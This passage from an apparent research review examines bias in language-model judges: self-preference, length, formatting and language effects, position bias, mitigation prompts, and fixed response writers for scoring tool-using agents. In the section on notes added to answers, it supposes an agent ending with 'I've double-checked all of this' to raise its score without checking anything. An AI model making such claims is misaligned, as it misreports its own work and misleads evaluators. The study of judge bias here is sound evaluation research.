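Second, the baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They write that it cancels a judge's general taste for certain styles or lengths. But the baseline averages over both directions of each pair of other models' answers, so it is the same whichever answer the judge prefers, as long as the preference is equally strong. The baseline is about half the rate at which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. If a judge likes bulleted lists and its own answers are full of them, the resulting advantage stays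 in the measured bias. That advantage may be undeserved, but it would come from style rather than authorship.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves most. They had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

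### The case that most of it is an artefact

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that many studies mistake confusion for favouritism. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong and then compares its answer with another model's correct one may choose its own because it can't tell which is right. In that case, it should be just as likely to choose any other model's wrong answer over the correct one.

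Their baseline tests this as follows:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or independent judges.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
4. Have the judge compare each of those losing answers with the reference answer in the same way.
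5. Subtract the average probability in step 4 from the probability in step 2, average the differences over all the questions and test whether the result is above zero.

A few of their results show how much the baseline can change. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and XSUM contains news articles to summarize in one sentence. The middle column is the published rate for the judge's own answers minus the published difference.

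| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for other models' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

The GPT-4 result comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summarization experiment. GPT-4 still chose its own inferior summaries nearly half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often. Once compared with that baseline, the original example of self-preference pointed the other way. (GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were inferior, after a small check against human judgments.)

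Roytburg and colleagues report that, across 37,448 queries, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained and about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant. They don't deny that the bias exists, but they think researchers have been looking for it in the wrong models.

The 10.4% figure comes from averaging percentage reductions over many combinations of judge and task. When a judge favoured other models' losing answers over its own, the reduction exceeded 100%. Those cases offset the judges that kept a large self-preference, so the average doesn't mean that a typical judge has a tenth of the bias previously reported. Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant bias of 10 to 20 points on mathematics, exam questions and programming. Larger models also tended to keep more of their bias, and evaluators usually want a large model as their judge. However, some of these results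 are based on few questions, and the Qwen result on MATH-500 used only 20.

### What the other side can answer

A judge can favour its own model simply because it is worst at judging questions it can't answer. All of its own model's mistakes are on such questions. Another model's mistakes will include some on questions the judge can answer, and the judge will catch most of those. Suppose a judge misses 50% of errors on questions it can't answer and 10% on the rest. It will pass half of its own model's errors. If another model makes as many errors but only half are on questions the judge can't answer, the judge will pass 30% of them. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline leaves out this advantage because it compares the judge's answers only with other losing answers to the same questions. That is reasonable for testing whether authorship matters, but someone reading a leaderboard would want the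 whole advantage counted.

The stand-ins in step 3 can also come from the judge's own model family. If the judge favours familiar text, it may favour those answers too, and subtracting them would then hide part of the bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Judges from four open model families compared answers from the same four families on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures a judge's preference for answers from other models in its family. The researchers tested whether each family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other three. The answers were the same for every judge, so their quality can't explain any difference between the judges' verdicts.

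In the table below, "support" is a family's average score across comparisons, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a verdict that changed with the order of the responses as 0.5. The naive gap is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the other families, so it reflects both the judge's bias and any real difference in quality.

| Family | Support from own judge | Support from the other judges | Same-family advantage | Naive gap |
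|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Qwen and Yi had the same advantage of 7.6 points, but the naive measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group, which inflated its naive gap, while Yi's were the weakest, which hid its gap.

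The average advantage was 6.7 points. A judge that merely can't tell two answers apart shouldn't favour its own family, but shared mistakes could produce this effect. If Qwen models tend to make the same error, a Qwen judge may accept it as correct. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human preferences, using 248 comparisons on which two annotators agreed. But the annotators had agreed on only about two-thirds of the cases they labelled, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

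Familiarity seems to explain much of the advantage. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Including this probability in the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%, though a smaller effect remained. As Awuni and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated by it. The result fits what Wataoka and colleagues found with older models.

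The judges in this study were also very sensitive to order, reversing their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Splitting those pairs evenly hides any family preference the judge would have shown on them. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to the models people use as judges now.

Overall, the evidence favours a real effect that varies a lot between judges and is usually much smaller than the raw gaps. But a few points are enough to matter in a close ranking. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours among the top ten models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Their 6.7 points measure something slightly different, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

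### A test on customer-service agents

The experiments so far used chat answers, summaries and exam questions. The closest test on agents is in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, where Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,500 customer complaints. A simulated customer complains about, say, a hotel room and reveals the details gradually, while the agent tries to resolve the problem. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fair the outcome was.

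Four models served as both agents and judges. Some judges are more generous than others, so Ng and colleagues first standardized the scores. They then calculated the preference advantage of judge j for conversation i:

dᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − ⅓ Σₖ≠ⱼ zᵢₖ

Here zᵢⱼ is how many standard deviations judge j's score for the conversation is above that judge's own average. The second term is the other three judges' average z. For example, suppose GPT-5 scores a conversation 0.8 standard deviations above its own average, and the other judges score it 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 above theirs. The others average 0.7, so GPT-5's preference advantage is 0.1.

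These are the average advantages for the four agents that also acted as judges:

| Judge | GPT-5 agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent | Qwen3-32B agent | Llama 3.3 70B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **0.09** | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.13 | **0.15** | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | −0.04 | **0.19** | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.22 | −0.19 | 0.07 | **0.27** |

Each of the four judges gave its largest advantage to its own model, and all four of these advantages were statistically significant. GPT-5 gave itself the smallest advantage and didn't favour the other GPT models. It showed no significant preference for GPT-4o and scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 lower than the other judges did.

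The two smaller advantages are hard to interpret because the measure compares judges only with one another. For any one agent, the four advantages must add up to zero (apart from rounding). The Llama judge marked GPT-5's conversations down by 0.22, which raises the other three judges' figures for GPT-5, including GPT-5's own 0.09. DeepSeek also gave itself an advantage of 0.15, barely more than the 0.13 it gave GPT-5.

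A judge that is bad at telling good conversations from poor ones will seem to favour weak agents and penalize strong ones. This could explain part of the pattern, since the Llama judge did mark down the two strongest agents. But it doesn't explain why the judge favoured its own model by 0.27 and the still weaker GPT-4o mini by only 0.06. Self-preference explains that difference better.

None of this changed which agent won. All four judges, including the DeepSeek judge, ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

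Ng and colleagues also checked whether the GPT-5 judge rewarded agents for writing more. They fitted this equation, where W is the total number of words the agent wrote in a conversation:

score = α + β·log(W) + (agent effect) + (scenario effect) + ε

The agent effect accounts for some agents being better than others, and the scenario effect accounts for some complaints being harder. β was −0.285 for the overall score, so longer responses tended to get lower scores. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the word count corresponds to a score about 0.2 points lower. The association was strongest for how the agent treated the customer (−0.554) and weakest for the fairness of the outcome (−0.066).

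This is reassuring about verbosity bias, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A conversation that goes badly may run longer, so poor handling could cause both the length and the low score. A clean test would have to change the length while keeping the content the same.

### When the score depends on tool results

The complaint-handling agents didn't call any tools, and Ng and colleagues leave company records and tool use to future work. The other experiments compared pieces of text. So none of these experiments measures how much self-preference would change the score of an agent whose main job is to fetch the right data and report it.

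There is some reason to expect judges to favour their own model less when they grade tool calls. Verma and colleagues note that research on judge bias has mostly studied fluent text, where a good judge matches people's preferences. Whether a call names the right tool and inputs is less a matter of taste. Results on grading with checklists also suggest this. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed grading criteria, and the smallest Gemma overrated itself by nearly 11 points. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

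A judge can favour its own model's text even when a question has one right answer, as Qwen2.5-72B did with its own wrong answers to mathematics problems. It had to work out the solutions itself, whereas a judge with the agent's trace only has to notice, for example, that the forecast tool returned 11°C and the response gives 17°C. Self-preference should therefore matter least where the trace shows whether the response is correct, and more for qualities such as tone or openness about what the response couldn't confirm. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

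Showing the judge the trace doesn't hide the author either, because search queries and written reasoning are also the agent's own text and may look just as familiar to a judge from the same model family. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) goes further, arguing that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems and not the agent's account of its work. A judge could then check whether a refund went through without reading the agent's prose, but it would still have to read the reply to assess how clearly it explained the refund.

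A direct test would give several judges the same tool results and change only which model wrote the final response. Evaluators can also avoid much of the problem by having one model write every final response, because those responses then contain none of the agents' own prose for the judge to favour.

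## Experiments that change length and style but keep the content

A response's length, layout or tone can also sway a judge, whichever model wrote it. Ordinary evaluation scores are poor evidence of this because long and short responses usually differ in other ways. In the complaint-handling study, longer responses tended to get lower scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports the opposite. On one of its two tasks, a doubling of answer length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better. Neither result isolates the effect of length, since a longer medical answer, for example, may cover more of what the patient needs.

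### The paired design

A cleaner test takes one response, changes a single surface feature, keeps the facts and checks whether the score moves. Here are two versions of the Tokyo forecast:

- "Expect rain in Tokyo tomorrow, with a high of 11°C."
- "Looking ahead to tomorrow's weather in Tokyo, you can expect that there will be rain, and that the temperature will reach a high of 11°C."

The second version is more than twice as long and tells the user nothing more. A judge that regularly scores such versions higher has verbosity bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, write the condition for an unbiased judge as:

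E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is a question with its answer, T is a rewrite that preserves the facts and logic, s is the judge's score, and E is the average over many cases. When the judge compares responses instead of scoring them, it should rate the original and the rewrite as a tie, or keep its earlier choice between two responses after one of them is padded.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of test for 12 biases with a system called CALM. A language model rewrites a response or adds a cue to the prompt, and the judge compares the pair again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Because verdicts also vary by chance, CALM also measures the consistency rate, the share that stay the same when nothing has changed. When one answer in each pair was made longer, ChatGPT kept 90.0% of its verdicts and GPT-4o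 kept 97.7%. Both kept 99.8% on an unaltered repeat. Emotional language had a larger effect, with robustness rates between 65.1% and 80.4% across the six judges.

A robustness rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. Ye and colleagues noticed that some judges penalized longer answers while others favored them.

Newer models still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies twelve tests in CALM's format to five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The median judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

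### Keeping the content fixed

If the rewrite also changes the content, even a perfect judge should change its score, and the test no longer measures bias. This is hard to avoid when a language model does the rewriting, because it may correct a wrong answer while padding it. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) checked for this by counting how often the supposedly wrong answer in a pair matched the right one. The share was 6.6% before rewriting and 8.5% after. The increase is small, but it would matter for a bias of one or two points.

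It isn't always clear what counts as content, either. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests how judges rate research ideas, treats confidence as part of an idea's style. That doesn't work for a tool-using agent. If the agent writes "It should be about 36,000 yen, but I couldn't confirm today's rate", the user learns that a tool failed. A rewrite that drops the second half to sound more confident removes that fact, and the judge should notice.

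Even prompts written to keep the content fixed can allow some changes to it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has GPT-4o lengthen the worse response in each pair by about half. The prompt forbids new facts but allows added examples that restate existing points, and a good example can make an explanation clearer. Formatting tests have a similar problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures style bias by putting a bullet in front of an answer, and the result depends on the answer's length.

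The best way to check that versions of different lengths are equal in quality is to ask people. Xu and colleagues had six graduate students compare 250 answers with versions that differed in length, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The averages ranged from 2.94 to 3.01 across four aspects of quality, and a statistical test put all four within 0.30 of 3. That is good enough for studying large score changes, but a tiny change in score could still be due to a tiny change in quality.

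### Padding and truncation in five judges

The most detailed test of length is by Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, who ran five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then expanded versions averaging 178 words that were supposed to add no new facts. The judge could pick either version or declare a tie. The bias score is:

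b = P(judge picks the longer version) − P(judge picks the shorter version)

A judge that always picks the longer version gets +1, one that always picks the shorter gets −1, and one that calls every pair a tie gets 0.

Three judges preferred the longer version: Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12).

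A judge may also prefer longer text because it favors complete answers and treats padding as completeness. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the longer answer really was better, each with a thorough answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 182. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that only counts words would also do well on this test, so it is informative only alongside the padding test. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the complete answer every time and didn't reward padding.

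The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means that Claude chose the shorter version six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called most of the other pairs ties. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was actually shorter than the original, so a judge that picked the longer text in those pairs was choosing the original. An early analysis assumed that the expanded version was always longer and concluded that every judge prefers concise answers, and one passage of the paper still repeats that conclusion. The corrected scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

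### Layout, tone and language

Layout had a larger effect than length for most of these judges. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a syntax for headings, lists and bold text. He showed each pair in both orders and scored the results in the same way. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

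Readers may also prefer markdown, in which case the judges would be right to favor it. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude chose markdown for every mathematics question but showed no preference on creative writing, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for seeing steps and formulas in a list, where they are easier to read.

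Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on 4,500 questions and found that changes for the worse affected scores more than changes for the better. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely, gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10, slightly longer versions 6.00, and shorter ones 5.24. The bias in this test was therefore mostly a penalty for short answers, which would not show up in a test that only adds padding.

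Some notes added to the unchanged answers moved scores further. A note that the response had been carefully revised raised the average to 6.61, and a note that most earlier reviewers disliked it lowered the average to 4.28. An agent that ends with "I've double-checked all of this" might raise its score in a similar way without having checked anything. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), LLM reviewers also gave higher scores to scientific papers rewritten in more confident language, and the increase was often large enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

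Translation changes an answer's wording but keeps its meaning. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions professionally translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. The researchers measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. When the questions were in English, most judges favoured English answers, even though the prompt told them to ignore the language.

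The familiarity effect that Wataoka and colleagues proposed to explain self-preference might also explain this. To test that, Zhou and colleagues compared judges' choices with the perplexity of each answer, after having GPT-4.1 reword the answers in the judge's own style so that unfamiliar phrasing wouldn't inflate the perplexity. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and language still helped predict the verdict after they accounted for perplexity, especially for less common languages such as Yoruba. A simpler explanation may be that some judges read Yoruba poorly, since two of them performed little better than chance on questions in Yoruba and Swahili.

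### Prompts that try to remove the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that adding this instruction left 97% to 99% of verdicts unchanged for four judges. This could mean either that length had little effect on those judges or that the instruction didn't work.

Soumik compared nine approaches, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The paper gives full results for four of the alternatives:

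- Order swap: run the comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- Rubric: score each response on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before choosing.
- Step-by-step reasoning: analyse the responses before choosing.
- Combined: use the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders.

The others included repeated runs, a panel of different judges and a reference answer. Soumik measured success as agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The table shows that agreement and the preference for longer text.

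| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

The combined prompt raised agreement for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-4o's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. It also pushed the same four judges towards longer text, possibly because a rubric with a line for completeness draws attention to how much a response covers. Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No approach reduced length bias for every judge.

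Four approaches and five judges make 20 comparisons with the baseline. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of them would look like a real effect even if no approach worked. Soumik therefore used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. In a regression that accounted for some cases being harder than others, five improvements passed the usual threshold. Three also passed the correction: the combined prompt for Claude (+11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5), and reasoning alone for Claude (+7.3). With McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where a new prompt fixed or broke a verdict, only the two combined-prompt results passed the correction. For Claude, the combined prompt fixed 69 verdicts and broke 23.

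The results were different on LLMBar, a set of comparisons where one response is clearly better but the other looks attractive. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, while the combined prompt lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked in someone else's tests will help.

### Position bias and the order swap

Soumik found almost no position bias when both responses were identical, with scores of 0.04 or less. This is an easy test, because the judge can call a tie. Other recent studies found strong effects. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second summary in 68 of its 142 order-dependent verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges on average favoured the first response on every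 criterion.

Stronger models can also be inconsistent. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Opus 4.6 often chose correctly when the two were shown in one order but not the other. In 92.0% of those cases, it identified the flaw when explaining its correct choice, so it could find the flaw but didn't do so reliably.

Judging every pair in both orders is still the standard remedy, but measured accuracy depends on how disagreements between the two verdicts are counted. Counting them as ties lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by as much as 11.1 points for GPT-4o, because every LLMBar pair has a right answer and a tie is always wrong. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the comparisons ties, while four of the judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time with the plain prompt, so some of the benefit of swapping the order on that benchmark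 may come from producing more ties. To rank agents, an evaluator can give each response half a point when the verdicts disagree, which cancels a constant preference for one position without claiming that the responses are equally good.

### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for these biases in the judge's internal calculations. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for an original answer and for its altered version, and used the differences to find a direction, v, that corresponds to each bias. They then changed the activations at one layer while the judge was working:

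h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers, h′ is the changed list, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction for a negative cue lowered the judge's score for an unaltered answer, as if the cue were there. Subtracting it while the judge scored an altered answer returned the score to nearly its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

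The directions were partly specific to each bias. Using the direction for a different bias worked less than half as well as using the right one, but still much better than using a random direction. This suggests that no single "unfairness" direction controls all the biases, which may help explain why a prompt can reduce one bias and increase another.

The activations also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks that weren't used to build it, the predictor ranked a case with a lowered score above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a model that read only the text. The method needs access to the judge's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. The detailed evidence comes from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues present the intervention as a way to study bias, not as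 a ready-made fix.

### Finding biases that nobody has listed

All these tests start with a bias that someone has already thought of. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to find others automatically:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to exploit a known bias.
2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices.
3. For each wrong choice, the judge explains its reasoning in more depth.
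4. The teacher reads the explanations, suggests new biases and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher applies each new bias to a separate set of questions with known answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

The system started from seven known biases and found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. These include preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match a source's wording. The second could matter for tool-using agents, since a judge with this bias would favour answers that paste in a tool's output over answers that explain it.

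Any rise in a judge's errors, however small, counts as a bias. The weakest judge had the most biases, but its verdicts were already close to random, and its error rate could easily rise by chance.

Length also seems to explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues suggest. When the teacher exploited a mixture of biases, the rewritten responses were about a third longer, and a Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting the responses back to roughly their original length lowered the error rate to 27.9%. The researchers conclude that length isn't the key factor because some of the increase remained, but most of it disappeared. However, cutting the text may also have removed whatever else was misleading the judge.

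Lai and colleagues then used the method to make a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, with 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4% of the time. The pairs all come from cases that had misled another judge in both orders, so these error rates aren't typical. But the gap shows how differently two capable judges can respond to the same misleading text.

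### Why one length correction won't fit every judge

The right length correction for a leaderboard depends on the judge model and its prompt. Deducting a fixed number of points for every extra hundred words might help if the judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which tends to give padded responses higher scores. With Claude Sonnet 4 and a plain prompt, the same deduction would penalize long responses that the judge had no tendency to score higher. Switching Claude to the combined prompt would change the right correction again.

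Length bias also varies between judges when they are compared with human raters. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human raters did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. The measured bias depends on the test as well. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which used a different measure on MT-Bench questions, reports almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, with GPT-4o-mini the highest at 0.010. It warns against applying that result to other tasks or rubrics. Any correction, including the statistical adjustments for length that some leaderboards use, therefore has to be estimated for the specific judge, prompt and task.

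Tool-using agents add a further difficulty because their extra words may contain evidence. Most of the experiments above used chat answers, exam questions or summaries, where a researcher can add words without adding facts, but an agent with a long trace has many more facts it could report. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), longer reports from research agents tended to score higher, partly because they met more of the grading criteria. But *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that the extra length in legal agents' answers was mostly headings, background and discussion of undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words.

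*BabelJudge* (2026) extends the paired design to the trace itself. It adds steps to a good sequence of tool calls and checks whether the judge prefers the longer one, and it also tests whether the judge notices a missing input or an altered tool result. A similar test for final responses could start with "Your 200 euros comes to about 36,000 yen" and compare three longer versions:

- One repeats the amount in more words.
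- One adds the rate of 180 yen to the euro, which the tool returned.
- One adds that the rate hasn't moved all week, which the tool didn't return.

A good judge shouldn't reward a response for padding. It may reward added details that the agent's trace supports, if the user would find them useful, and it should penalize added details that the trace doesn't support. The judge needs the trace to tell supported details from unsupported ones, and a correction based on word count would treat the two almost identically.

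## Fixing the response writer, and other ways to separate tool use from writing

Two agents can fetch the same forecast and get different scores because one writes it up better, or in a style the judge prefers. Bias-reducing prompts and length corrections address these differences after the responses are written. An evaluator can also prevent them by giving every agent's trace to one fixed response writer.

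### What a judge's score adds together

A simple model shows what this achieves. Suppose agent a carries out a task, writer w turns the trace into a response, and judge j scores it:

S = E(a) + W(w) + L(j, w) + I(a, w) + ε

- E is the value of the evidence the agent gathered.
- W is the writer's skill.
- L is how far the judge overrates or underrates that writer's text.
- I is the interaction, meaning how much better or worse this writer does with this agent's traces than the other terms predict.
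- ε is noise.

Normally each agent writes its own responses, so the difference between agents A and B contains all five terms:

S_A − S_B = [E(A) − E(B)] + [W(A) − W(B)] + [L(j, A) − L(j, B)] + [I(A, A) − I(B, B)] + noise

With a fixed writer f, W(f) and L(j, f) are the same numbers in both scores, and they cancel:

S_A − S_B = [E(A) − E(B)] + [I(A, f) − I(B, f)] + noise

More tasks reduce the noise. They don't remove the interaction.

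Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which the interaction and the noise are zero:

| | Evidence | Writer's skill | Judge's preference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, own writing | 70 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Agent B, own writing | 60 | 12 | 6 | 78 |
| Agent A, fixed writer | 70 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| Agent B, fixed writer | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |

Agent A gathers better evidence but loses by 3 points when each agent writes its own response. When the fixed writer writes both responses, Agent A wins by 10 points, which equals the difference in evidence.

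The absolute scores still don't measure evidence alone. Agent A gets 80 for evidence worth 70, and a weaker writer with a skill of 3 and a preference of −1 would lower the two scores to 72 and 62. Scores for responses by different writers therefore don't belong on the same leaderboard. An evaluator who upgrades the writer has to regenerate and rejudge every agent's responses, but can reuse the saved traces.

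The model also assumes that the terms add up, which they can't do on a scale that stops at 10. If the fixed writer is so good that most responses get a 9 or 10, the difference in score between good and excellent evidence mostly disappears.

### ToolGrad, with a fixed writer and then with none

The clearest published case is the evaluation in *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025), which first held the response writer fixed and later removed it. The paper proposes making training data for tool use by building a working chain of tool calls first and then writing a user's question to fit it. Zhou and colleagues trained small Gemma 3 models on this data and tested them on ToolBench, the benchmark that Qin and colleagues built for ToolLLM.

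In the August 2025 version, GPT-4.1 was the judge. It received the user's query, the trace, the response and a ground-truth response for reference. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the responses for every model under test, so that differences in writing skill wouldn't affect the scores.

The 2026 version, published in the ACL proceedings, drops the response. Four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) see only the query and the trace. The reason, given in the appendix, is that the writer may answer the user's question even when the agent made no tool call. The judge would then credit the agent for the writer's own knowledge. Removing the response also suits the models under test, which are prompted in training to output only tool calls.

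The judges' prompt asks whether the retrieved data would be enough to answer the query, and forbids them to assume that the agent could fill in the rest from its own knowledge. They work in three steps:

1. Split the query into separate requests.
2. Score each request from 0 to 100. The marked points are 0 for no information, 25 for a call that returned only an error, 50 for partial data, 75 for nearly everything and 100 for everything. Scores in between are allowed.
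3. Average the scores.

Suppose the user wants a documentary on Vimeo and a streaming link for a YouTube video. If the Vimeo search works and the YouTube call fails, the score is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50.

The prompt's scoring rules conflict. One rule gives 0 to any trace in which every call returned an error, and it lists invalid inputs as an example of an error. But the scale gives 25 to a call that failed because of an invalid input, because the error message could help the agent with its next step. This could matter a lot, because the 12 models' average scores ranged from only 6.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 19.6 for the largest ToolGrad model. If 40% of a model's traces contained only calls with invalid inputs, the choice between 0 and 25 would change its average by 10 points. The scores are also low because some ToolBench queries can't be solved with the tools supplied, and because the models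 had to choose all their calls before seeing any results.

Zhou, Uehara and colleagues checked the judges against two volunteers, both programmers in the AI industry. The volunteers rated all 12 models' answers to 8 randomly chosen queries, which gave 96 ratings each. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the judges' average scores.

That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the 96 ratings are not independent because they cover only 8 queries. If one of the queries was unsolvable, all 12 models probably scored close to 0 on it, and the judges and volunteers would have agreed easily. One of the researchers also split the queries into requests by hand for the volunteers, so the check doesn't cover the judges' own splitting. The judges could also be consistently too generous and still correlate highly with the volunteers. The paper gives no figure for how well the two volunteers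 agreed with each other.

Trace-only judging measures only tool use, because the judge never sees the response. It can't notice, for example, that the response gives the high in Tokyo as 17°C when the tool returned 11°C. Trace-only judging also changes both the judge's input and its task, and Mohammadi shows that the two have separate effects. The study tested each combination of what the judge saw (only the response, or all the steps) and what it had to do (judge the response, or check each step). The judge needed to see the steps to detect any fault that left the response unchanged. The instruction also mattered for detecting two kinds of fault, wrong tools and invented inputs.

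The judge's output format may also affect its decisions. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with a different format, it repeated its decision on only 289 of 400 runs. Its apparent detection rate for faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge could not actually detect these faults either time, because the replies contained no sign of them. When ToolGrad removed the response, it also changed the judges and the scoring, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the fixed writer had affected the scores.

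### What a fixed writer doesn't control

The reason for dropping the writer from ToolGrad applies to any writer that knows a lot. As a second illustration, suppose agent A gathers 80% of what a set of questions needs and agent B gathers 50%. The fixed writer correctly fills 40% of whatever is missing from memory. If f is the share it fills, then:

S = E + f(100 − E)

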